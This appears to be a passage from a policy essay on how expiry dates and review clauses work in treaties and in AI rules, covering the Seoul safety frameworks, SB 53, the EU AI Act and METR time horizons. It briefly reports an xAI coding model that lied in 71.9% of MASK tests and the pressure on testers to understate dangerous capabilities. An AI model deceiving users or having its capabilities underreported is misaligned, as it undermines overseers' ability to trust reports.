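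AI treaties seem to meet the main condition for a fixed term, since nobody knows which countries would gain most from a given rule in ten years. However, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), a detailed summary of the model, notes that renegotiation in the model reflects new information but not changes in bargaining power. In practice, a government that had pulled ahead in AI by the expiry date would probably demand better terms, as in the Nash example. A government that expects to fall behind might therefore prefer a long treaty, if the leader would keep to it.

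Coffee exporters faced a similar problem in 1962, when they negotiated export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted shares that could change. They settled on an agreement with a limited term (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983. The United States, which joined mainly to keep Latin American economies stable during the Cold War, would probably not have accepted a permanent cartel.

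### How common fixed terms are

Koremenos and her coders studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. Most had a fixed term. One group of coders judged how uncertain the governments had been about the consequences of cooperating, and another recorded the contents of the clauses, so that neither task would influence the other.

The table combines figures from three sources. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2009) used an earlier sample of 145 agreements. The other two sources are *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her later book, and Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*.

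| Field | Agreements made under high uncertainty | Agreements with a fixed term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics | 80% | Over 80% |
| Environment | 48% | Just over half |
| Security | 68% | About half |

Economic and environmental agreements fit the theory. Security agreements fit it less well, since many have no fixed term despite high uncertainty. Those with a fixed term last five years on average. Koremenos's statistical tests, which compare individual agreements as well as whole fields, support the link between uncertainty and fixed terms.

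The sample includes only concluded agreements, so these figures can't show whether a fixed term rescues talks that would otherwise fail. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) provides more relevant evidence, finding that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. Some of that difference may arise because governments choose short terms for easier subjects.

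A short-term treaty isn't necessarily a weak commitment. Koremenos argues that commitment should be judged by how long the cooperation lasts, not how long each agreement does. Coffee quotas, for example, lasted for decades through a series of agreements. She also points out that governments can easily sign a permanent treaty if it is vague and requires little of them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's twenty-five years

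Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. America's European allies objected, partly because they worried about its effect on their industries. Switzerland, in a submission quoted by Onderco, wrote that an indefinite commitment "seemed hardly conceivable" in a field developing as fast as nuclear science. Italy's representative compared an unchangeable treaty to an "iron corset" that might burst. Germany wanted a term of five to ten years. The compromise was a term of 25 years, after which the members would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

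By the time of that decision, in 1995, the Europeans had lost most of their earlier fears. Opposition to an indefinite extension now came mainly from non-aligned countries, which thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Some of them favoured a rolling extension, which would renew the treaty for a series of fixed periods. In the "green light" version, members would have to vote for each new period, while in the "red light" version the treaty would continue unless a majority voted to stop it. Another idea was to extend the treaty only on certain conditions.

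More than 100 countries sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. But its supporters wanted to avoid a vote, because a large, angry minority might have weakened the treaty. This gave the countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. In return for letting the extension pass without a vote, they got stronger review conferences and a set of principles that called for a test ban by 1996, talks on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons, and further cuts in arsenals. The conference also backed a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East.

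Horovitz and Schneider (2026) write in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* that governments fell well short of what they agreed at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conferences of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Governments finished the text of the nuclear test ban treaty on time, but it still isn't in force. They have not negotiated a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, and the Middle East has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

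The extension, by contrast, was permanent. Members without nuclear weapons can still criticise the nuclear powers at a review conference every five years, but the treaty continues even if the conference fails. The conference of April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was that the United States insisted on mentioning Iran's nuclear programme and Iran refused. Before that, the nuclear powers had shown little willingness to repeat old disarmament pledges, let alone make new ones.

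The non-aligned countries could have kept more influence with a rolling extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they would have taken a risk. Another 25-year term would have ended in 2020, when relations between the nuclear powers were much worse than in 1995. Most members without nuclear weapons want the treaty to survive, because it also stops their neighbours from building them. A threat to let it lapse would therefore have been hard to believe, which probably limited their bargaining power even in 1995.

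Koremenos uses the treaty as her main case study, and it fits her model well in one respect. Governments chose a fixed term while they were unsure of the consequences and made the treaty permanent once they had learned more. But by 1995 the non-aligned countries' main doubt was whether the nuclear powers would keep their promise to disarm. A permanent extension couldn't resolve that doubt, and it removed one of the few ways those countries had to press the nuclear powers on disarmament.

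### How the Montreal Protocol turned limits into bans

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, began with fairly modest limits. Industrial countries agreed to freeze and then halve their use of five CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to freeze their use of three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but they had not yet established its cause when negotiations ended.

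The negotiators therefore wrote regular reviews into the treaty. From 1990, and at least every four years after that, the members must assess the limits using new scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts to prepare it.

They also made the existing limits easy to tighten. The members must try for consensus, but if that fails, a qualified majority can decide. In 1987 this meant two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least half of all members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other members. A tighter limit normally takes effect six months after the members receive official notice of it, without ratification by any parliament, and binds even those that voted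 against it.

The evidence soon became much clearer. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that chlorine from man-made chemicals was the main cause of the ozone hole. The first scientific assessment under the treaty, in 1989, warned that the hole would persist even if every country kept to the 1987 limits. Members then tightened the rules twice in less than three years. The table gives the limits for industrial countries, without exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

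| Where and when members agreed | The five original CFCs | The three original halons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of 1986 levels from mid-1998 | Frozen at 1986 levels from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | Phased out by 2000 | Phased out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phased out by 1996 | Phased out by 1994 |

The members agreed to these changes by consensus, as they usually do. The possibility of a vote probably still helped them reach agreement, as it did in the pandemic talks.

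The technical experts mattered as much as the atmospheric scientists. Their panels included engineers from the industries that used the chemicals, and reported where substitutes already worked. This made it harder for an individual company to claim that it had no alternative.

Other conditions helped the Montreal Protocol's review clause lead to large cuts in CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It could also expect to sell substitutes. Industrial countries set up a fund in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the change, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If substitutes had been much more expensive, the same review panels and voting rule might have produced far smaller cuts.

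A majority can tighten limits only on chemicals the treaty already covers. HFCs replaced many CFCs and don't damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. To limit them, members had to agree on an amendment in 2016, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

### New climate pledges every five years

Under the Paris Agreement, governments make new pledges every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Before each round, governments assess their collective progress in a "global stocktake", using work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and other evidence. The first stocktake ended in December 2023, and the pledges for 2035 were due by 10 February 2025.

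Only 13 of the agreement's 195 parties met that date. One was the United States, where the outgoing Biden administration had filed a pledge in December, a month before President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal. A few days before the deadline, the head of the UN's climate office had said that governments could reasonably take longer to write good plans, but should finish by September.

By the end of September, 64 parties had filed, and around 120 had by the end of that November's climate conference in Belém, Brazil. China and the EU both filed in the last few weeks before the conference began. The conference seems to have put more pressure on governments than the official February deadline, which carried no penalty, because leaders didn't want to arrive without a pledge.

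The new pledges were only a modest improvement. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that fully implementing all pledges would limit warming this century to 2.3–2.5°C, down from 2.6–2.8°C in its estimate a year earlier. Changes in method accounted for about a tenth of a degree of that improvement, and the American withdrawal was expected to cancel another tenth.

### What made a review change the rules

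Members of all these treaties have met often, but only the Montreal Protocol's members repeatedly used reviews to tighten binding limits on one another. They had new evidence that the old limits were too weak. They also had panels whose job was to produce such evidence before each review, so a government couldn't avoid an assessment because it expected to dislike the findings. And they could tighten the limits without waiting for dozens of parliaments to approve the change.

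Evidence and experts aren't enough by themselves to ensure a strong response. Climate science is at least as well organised as ozone science, but under the Paris Agreement each government decides how to respond to it, and can move quickly, file a weak pledge or file none.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is extremely difficult to change. An amendment needs approval and then ratification by a majority of all members, including all five nuclear powers and every member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody has ever amended the treaty, so its reviews can produce new promises but hardly ever new obligations.

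Few governments would let a majority rewrite a whole treaty for them. Governments accepted the Montreal rule partly because it was narrow. A vote could change the limits on listed chemicals but couldn't add chemicals to the list. An AI treaty could make a similar distinction, for example by letting a qualified majority adjust a threshold for computing power but requiring ratification before the treaty could cover a new kind of system.

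The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its reports could provide some of the evidence for such decisions, but no global AI treaty sets limits that governments could adjust in response. The panel's mandate also allows it only to summarise evidence, not to recommend policies.

### How New START ended

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, shows what can go wrong when a treaty expires. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was to last ten years and could be extended by up to five. In 2021, the two governments extended it by the full five years, two days before it was due to expire. Because the treaty already allowed this, President Biden didn't need a new vote in the Senate.

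They couldn't use it again, so keeping binding limits after 5 February 2026 would have required a new agreement. The treaty had already weakened by then. American and Russian inspectors had made 18 visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, but Russia halted access to inspections in 2023, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*. Some people were calling the agreement a "zombie" treaty.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year. The offer didn't include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired. The world's two largest nuclear arsenals then had no caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

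Trump said he wanted a better treaty. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials wanted it to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START had left out, and to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at this stage, saying the United States and Russia should make cuts first. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This promise is useful, but Russia can withdraw it at any time, and nobody can inspect its arsenal to check that it is complying.

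By late November the countries had not replaced the treaty. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Before the summit, the three governments were reportedly discussing a mutual commitment to restrict the use of AI in nuclear arsenals (The Moscow Times, *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use*, 2026). But on 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early talks on nuclear disarmament (RT, *Рябков*, 2026).

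### The gap after an expiry date

Expiry is supposed to make governments renegotiate, but it can leave them with no rules, even when both sides want a new treaty. START I expired in December 2009 while the United States and Russia were still negotiating New START, and they went without inspections for over a year. The International Coffee Agreement's quotas ended in 1989 when members couldn't agree on new ones, and coffee prices roughly halved over the next few years, which hurt many farmers. Koremenos still treats the end of the quotas as a success because the problems that led to them had been solved.

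The prospect of a gap also affects the bargaining before a treaty expires, because it favours whichever government can better do without the treaty. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if both abandoned the limits. If she is right, letting the treaty expire strengthened Russia's position in any later talks.

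Negotiators can reduce this risk by changing what happens if they fail to agree. In the 1960s Italy proposed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should renew automatically for another term, but that any member could leave at that point with six months' notice. Another option, the "red light" extension, would have extended the treaty for everyone unless a majority stopped it. A treaty could also keep the old rules in force for a year or two after the expiry date if the members are still negotiating.

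These arrangements protect against a gap but make renegotiation less likely, because members that like the old rules can keep them by refusing to agree to new ones. An expiry date instead favours members that would rather have no rules. The better default depends on whether keeping old rules or having none would do more harm. If a treaty restricts something dangerous that countries could build quickly during a gap, it is probably safer to keep the rules in force and let a qualified majority adjust them.

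## AI laws and company promises with end dates or review dates

A company can usually change its own promises whenever it likes, unlike governments, which need one another's agreement to change a treaty. AI companies have still made promises with dates attached. The best test of such a promise began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### Sixteen companies and a date in Paris

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). "In the extreme", it would not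 develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

Each company could keep this promise without anyone else's consent and had almost nine months to do so. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed. The table shows what the 16 companies produced.

| Result | Companies |
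| --- | --- |
| A framework well before the summit | Anthropic, Google, Naver, OpenAI |
| A framework in roughly the last two weeks | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft |
| Only a draft by the summit | xAI |
| A narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the 16 therefore met the deadline with a full framework, and five of them seem to have published in the two weeks before it. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four frameworks that met its definition, one of them from Magic, a company outside the original 16. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) reported that Meta released its framework in the week before the summit, and G42 (2025) announced its own on 6 February. In the narrower documents, IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung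 wrote about AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

This looks like the deadline effect, although the companies weren't bargaining over anything. Some probably just put off the work. But companies also had a reason to wait and see how much their competitors would promise before promising more themselves, and ministers and journalists would be paying attention at the summit.

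Four more companies signed later, and two of them, Magic and Nvidia, published frameworks. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories had done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and France's Mistral still had no public framework in the summer of 2026.

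A few days after the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies on every part of the promise. It found that ten had fallen short, including Meta, which had published on time. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

### How xAI missed two dates and met a third

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, arrived at the Paris deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. It set itself a new date of 10 May 2025 for the final version and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. xAI (2025) finally published a fuller framework on 20 August, six months after the summit.

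In one unusually clear rule, xAI's August framework barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they have reason to think are false. About a week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied in 71.9% of cases. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI defended the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding.

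California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. xAI (2025) replaced its August document with one dated 30 December, two days before the law took effect, and stated in it that the framework complied with the law. xAI (2026) followed with another version on 30 June.

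xAI missed the voluntary Seoul deadline by six months but met the legal one. It is only one company, though, and by December it already had a document to build on. The fine is also unlikely to have been much of a deterrent. Still, a company that breaks a law has to deal with a state attorney general, whereas the main consequence for xAI of missing the Seoul deadline was a bad grade from a watchdog.

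### What the frameworks commit companies to

Companies can more easily publish a safety framework on time if it doesn't promise much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

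The comparison is harsh, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But the companies could have done much better by borrowing from each other's frameworks. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The biggest weakness was how much freedom the companies kept. Many wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, without specifying who would decide. Several measured their own risks against what competitors were doing. Most said almost nothing about how they would look for dangers nobody had thought of yet, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audits.

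Anthropic published first and Cohere was among the last, but Cohere would probably have scored badly on catastrophic risks regardless of the deadline, because it wrote mainly about risks to its business customers. Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows why vague wording matters. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, a rating that seemed, under OpenAI's framework, to require safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard, but argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven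 Adler, found the wording clear. As Gallagher notes, no independent body could settle the question before the release.

### How the promises changed

All 12 frameworks include a way to update them, which is sensible when the technology changes so fast. The Seoul text allows updates if companies explain them publicly, but updating also lets a company weaken its promise without breaking it.

Some of the changes made the frameworks stronger:

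- Google DeepMind added manipulation, misaligned models and the company's own internal use of its models to the risks it covers.
- Meta's first framework dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Its replacement, from April 2026, also covers loss of control over AI.
- Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and provides for outside reviews.

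The frameworks' results in METR's comparison also improved slightly during 2025. In March, METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven. By December, it found them in nine and eight, respectively. The increase for development came from Nvidia, which doesn't appear to have revised its framework in between, so part of the improvement may come from a change in how METR read the documents.

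The companies' most important promise was to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped it. Some now make their response depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind had already said, in the version it published just before the Paris summit, that adopting its protocols might depend on other organisations adopting similar ones.

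Anthropic's change got the most attention because its commitment had been the strongest. Until February 2026, it promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. It then replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

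Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If finding a danger means stopping work while competitors carry on, testers have a strong reason not to find it. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

This is a real problem, and removing the automatic pause may well make the company's risk reports more honest. But an honest report of a serious danger is much less useful if the company doesn't have to act on it. The usual way to handle such a conflict is to have someone outside the company do the measuring. That would have let Anthropic keep the pause, but it wouldn't have solved the problem of competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both since supported the idea of a pause that the leading companies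 in several countries, including China, would begin together under terms they could verify, though neither has offered to pause first.

It's debatable whether the companies have broken the Seoul commitments, which have no expiry date and no exception for the behaviour of competitors. A company could argue that it promised only to explain changes in its approach, and that it has done so. That seems a stretch, because it mainly promised not to build a model whose risks it can't control, and the approach was how it would keep that promise.

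### When a promise becomes law

SB 53 made part of the Seoul promise a legal duty, but companies decide most of what goes into their frameworks. A large developer has to review its framework at least once a year. It can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

Anthropic had supported the bill. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published the Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, says the compliance framework is much less substantial than the voluntary policy because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Companies have a good reason to promise less in a document when they can be fined for breaking the promises in it.

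The law may still be worth having. It covers companies that never went to Seoul, and officials can tighten it later. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy writer, sees its lack of detailed standards as a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to know which standards are best. But if companies choose their own standards, someone needs to check whether those standards are any good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as Gallagher summarises it, found that the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain and that outside checks on compliance were limited. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large developers, but only from 2028.

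### Promises that would last until regulation arrived

The Seoul promises had a start date but no end date. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made promises to the White House that took effect immediately. They said they intended the promises to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

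The companies made eight promises. They would test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They would also study AI's risks to society and use AI to work on society's biggest problems.

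Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies kept these promises unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights. On weights, the 16 companies scored 17% on average, and 11 scored zero. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better overall. The scores rely on what companies disclose, and companies may have good reasons to keep security details private, so the gap in actual protection is probably smaller.

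It is unclear whether the promises have ended. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Congress hasn't passed a law on the same issues. California and the EU now regulate several of them, but neither set of rules applies to the whole United States or covers all eight promises.

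Nobody was responsible for deciding when regulation had arrived and the promises had ended. A company that wants to be free of them can cite regulation in California, and a critic can answer that the White House meant federal rules. An expiry date would have avoided this argument, though it might also have ended the promises before anything replaced them. The companies could not have named the replacement law in 2023, but they could have agreed to announce when they considered the promises over, and why.

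The expiry clause in the White House list may matter less in practice than it seems, because the Seoul text commits its signatories to almost the same eight practices and doesn't mention regulation replacing them. Ten companies signed both, so they would still be committed to nearly the same practices if the White House list expired.

Binding federal policy can also be short-lived. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 memorandum that required US agencies to notify people when using AI in certain decisions and to let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories of the AI that agencies use.

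### A ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The number of state AI laws had grown from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024. Supporters of the pause argued that companies couldn't follow 50 different sets of rules and that Congress needed time to write a national one.

A moratorium of this kind sets an end date for a period without rules. Ten years is a very long time for such a period in AI, given that OpenAI was founded less than ten years before the vote.

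The moratorium would also have made a national law harder to pass. AI companies would normally have a reason to support a federal law that cost them less than the state laws it replaced. Under the moratorium, they would have paid nothing until Congress acted, so they would have done better to oppose any federal law until the ten years were nearly over. Congress would have had more time to pass a bill, but the companies best placed to help would have wanted it to fail. A one-year moratorium would have had much less of this effect.

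In the Senate, supporters tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. In late June Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed on a version that would halve the term to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protect children online. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The shorter term didn't save it, probably because the main objection was to having no rules, and most critics still thought five years was too long.

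In December 2025, after an attempt to add a similar measure to a defence bill failed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override a state law, so in March 2026 the administration asked Congress to do it. Gallagher notes that its proposals included no federal safety requirements for AI developers to replace the state ones. The newer proposals that Gaikwad and colleagues reviewed focus on AI development and leave states free to set rules for the AI they buy. Congress has not enacted any of them.

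### Who reviews the EU's rules

A review clause can't leave a gap in the rules, but it leads to change only if the reviewer has the power to act or can persuade someone who does.

The AI Act requires the European Commission to assess every year whether to change the list of banned practices and the list of high-risk uses. By August 2028 the Commission must also report on matters such as whether the high-risk list needs new areas, and by August 2029 it must report on the whole Act. It must repeat both reports every four years.

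The Commission can act on some of its findings without proposing a new law. It can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within one of the eight areas already in the Act, such as education or policing, and is at least as risky as those on the list. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission has to propose a new law to add a ninth area or ban a practice, much as the Montreal Protocol's members need an amendment to cover new chemicals.

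The Commission's powers to make such changes last five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically for another five, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Some governments suggested the same "red light" arrangement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The one ban added so far, on non-consensual sexual images, came from the 2026 amendment rather than a scheduled review. Lawmakers passed that amendment because an application date was approaching. Similarly, Colorado's legislature postponed a broad AI law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it could apply. In both places, lawmakers have so far reconsidered the rules more because duties were about to begin than because an evaluation was scheduled. The drawback is that companies are likely to lobby hardest just before new duties begin, so reviews prompted this way will tend to favour lighter rules.

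### The code of practice and California's definitions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models should be easier to change than the AI Act, since lawmakers don't have to vote on changes. The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage reviews of the code "as appropriate", especially as technical standards emerge, but doesn't set an interval. No review appears to have changed the code yet.

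Companies that sign the code also have to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. They send these frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral, a signatory, may have given the EU a framework that the public can't see. The AI Office can't easily use a review to make the code much stricter, because signing is voluntary. A company that dislikes a new version can refuse it and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

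California's law has the most specific review clause of the three. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the three definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Those definitions depend on computing power and, for large developers, on annual revenue above $500 million. Reviewing them regularly makes sense because a fixed definition can become outdated within a year or two, and checking three is manageable.

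But the department can only recommend. Changing a definition takes a new law, and the legislature doesn't have to respond. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest checking whether an AI policy names who must act next, by when, and which later law or rule will enforce the commitment. California's clause specifies who must make the recommendations and by when, but sets no deadline for the legislature to act on them. The first recommendations aren't due until next month, so the clause hasn't changed anything yet.

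Gallagher points to US accounting as a model for a stronger arrangement. A private board of experts writes the accounting standards that companies must follow, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. The board can update a standard without asking Congress. An AI equivalent could revise tests and safeguards as models change, while legislators decided what the rules were meant to achieve. It would have to avoid the delays and possible conflicts of interest in the EU's work on technical standards. Paying the board from public funds or a fee on developers would help prevent conflicts of interest, and letting the regulator write the standards if the board missed its date would help prevent delays.

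### The dates and their results

The table covers the main dates as of early December 2026.

| Promise or rule | Date | Who has to act | Consequence of missing it | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul safety frameworks | 10 February 2025 | Each company | Bad publicity | 9 of the 16 original signatories published full frameworks on time |
| xAI's final framework | 10 May 2025 | xAI | Bad publicity | Published on 20 August 2025 |
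| White House commitments | Until regulation on the same issues | Each company | None | No federal law, and no agreed end |
| US moratorium on state AI laws | Ten years, then five in a compromise | Congress | States could have enforced their laws again when it ended | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Frameworks under California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Large developers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | xAI published a new framework two days before; Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner one |
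| AI Act: review of bans and high-risk uses | Every year | European Commission | The existing lists stay in force | The only new ban came from a separate amendment |
| AI Act: review of the whole law | August 2029, then every four years | European Commission | The Act stays in force | Not yet due |
| EU code of practice: review | No interval in the Act | AI Office | The existing code stays in use | No sign of a change |
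| SB 53: review of definitions | 1 January 2027, then every year | California Department of Technology, then the legislature | The existing definitions stay in force | Not yet due |

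## Setting dates by AI capability instead of the calendar

A yearly review takes place on schedule whether AI has changed a lot or hardly at all. If negotiators could measure how fast AI is improving, they could work out how often to review a rule, or use the measurement to trigger a review.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing. It isn't how long a model can work alone. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

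According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. If *h* is the time a person needs and *H* is the agent's time horizon, the curve puts the agent's chance of success at

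1/(1 + (*h*/*H*)^*b*)

where *b* measures how sharply success falls off. When *h* equals *H*, the chance is one half.

The 50% success rate used to define a time horizon can hide a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

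Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The tasks changed, so comparing these figures gives only a rough idea of the growth.

### From a doubling time to a review date

If the doubling time is *D* months, then *t* months contain *t*/*D* doublings, and the time horizon grows by a factor of

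2^(*t*/*D*)

If *D* is 3.6, the horizon doubles 3.33 times a year, so it grows about 10-fold in one year, 100-fold in two and 100,000-fold in five.

Governments can also use the formula the other way round. Suppose they are willing to let the horizon grow by a factor *k* before they look at a rule again. Setting *k* equal to 2^(*t*/*D*) and solving for *t* gives the interval between reviews:

*t* = *D* × log2(*k*)

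If *k* is 4, log2(*k*) is 2 and the interval is 7.2 months. Choosing *k* requires a judgement about the rule. A rule written for AI that can do a day's work at a time may need rethinking once AI can do four days' work, while a ban on sexual images made without consent would probably need no change.

The interval also depends on *D*, which has varied. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

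| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Growth in five years | Review interval if *k* = 4 | Review interval if *k* = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold | 100,000-fold | 7.2 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 380-fold | 14 months | 23 months |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 32-fold | 24 months | 40 months |

At the current pace, a yearly review therefore suits only rules that can tolerate tenfold growth in the horizon. The Montreal Protocol's members reassess its limits at least every four years. If an AI treaty copied this interval, the horizon would grow about 10,000-fold between reviews, or more than 100-fold at the older, slower pace.

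### Why five years is too far to extrapolate

After a 100,000-fold increase from 27 hours, AI could complete tasks that take a person about 1,400 years. Nobody could set such a task or pay someone to attempt it for comparison. With a doubling time of seven months, the same calculation gives tasks of about five years. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than 270, although their doubling times differ by less than a factor of two.

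Even forecasts for a single year can fail within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The record then was about five hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra already thought the prediction was much too low.

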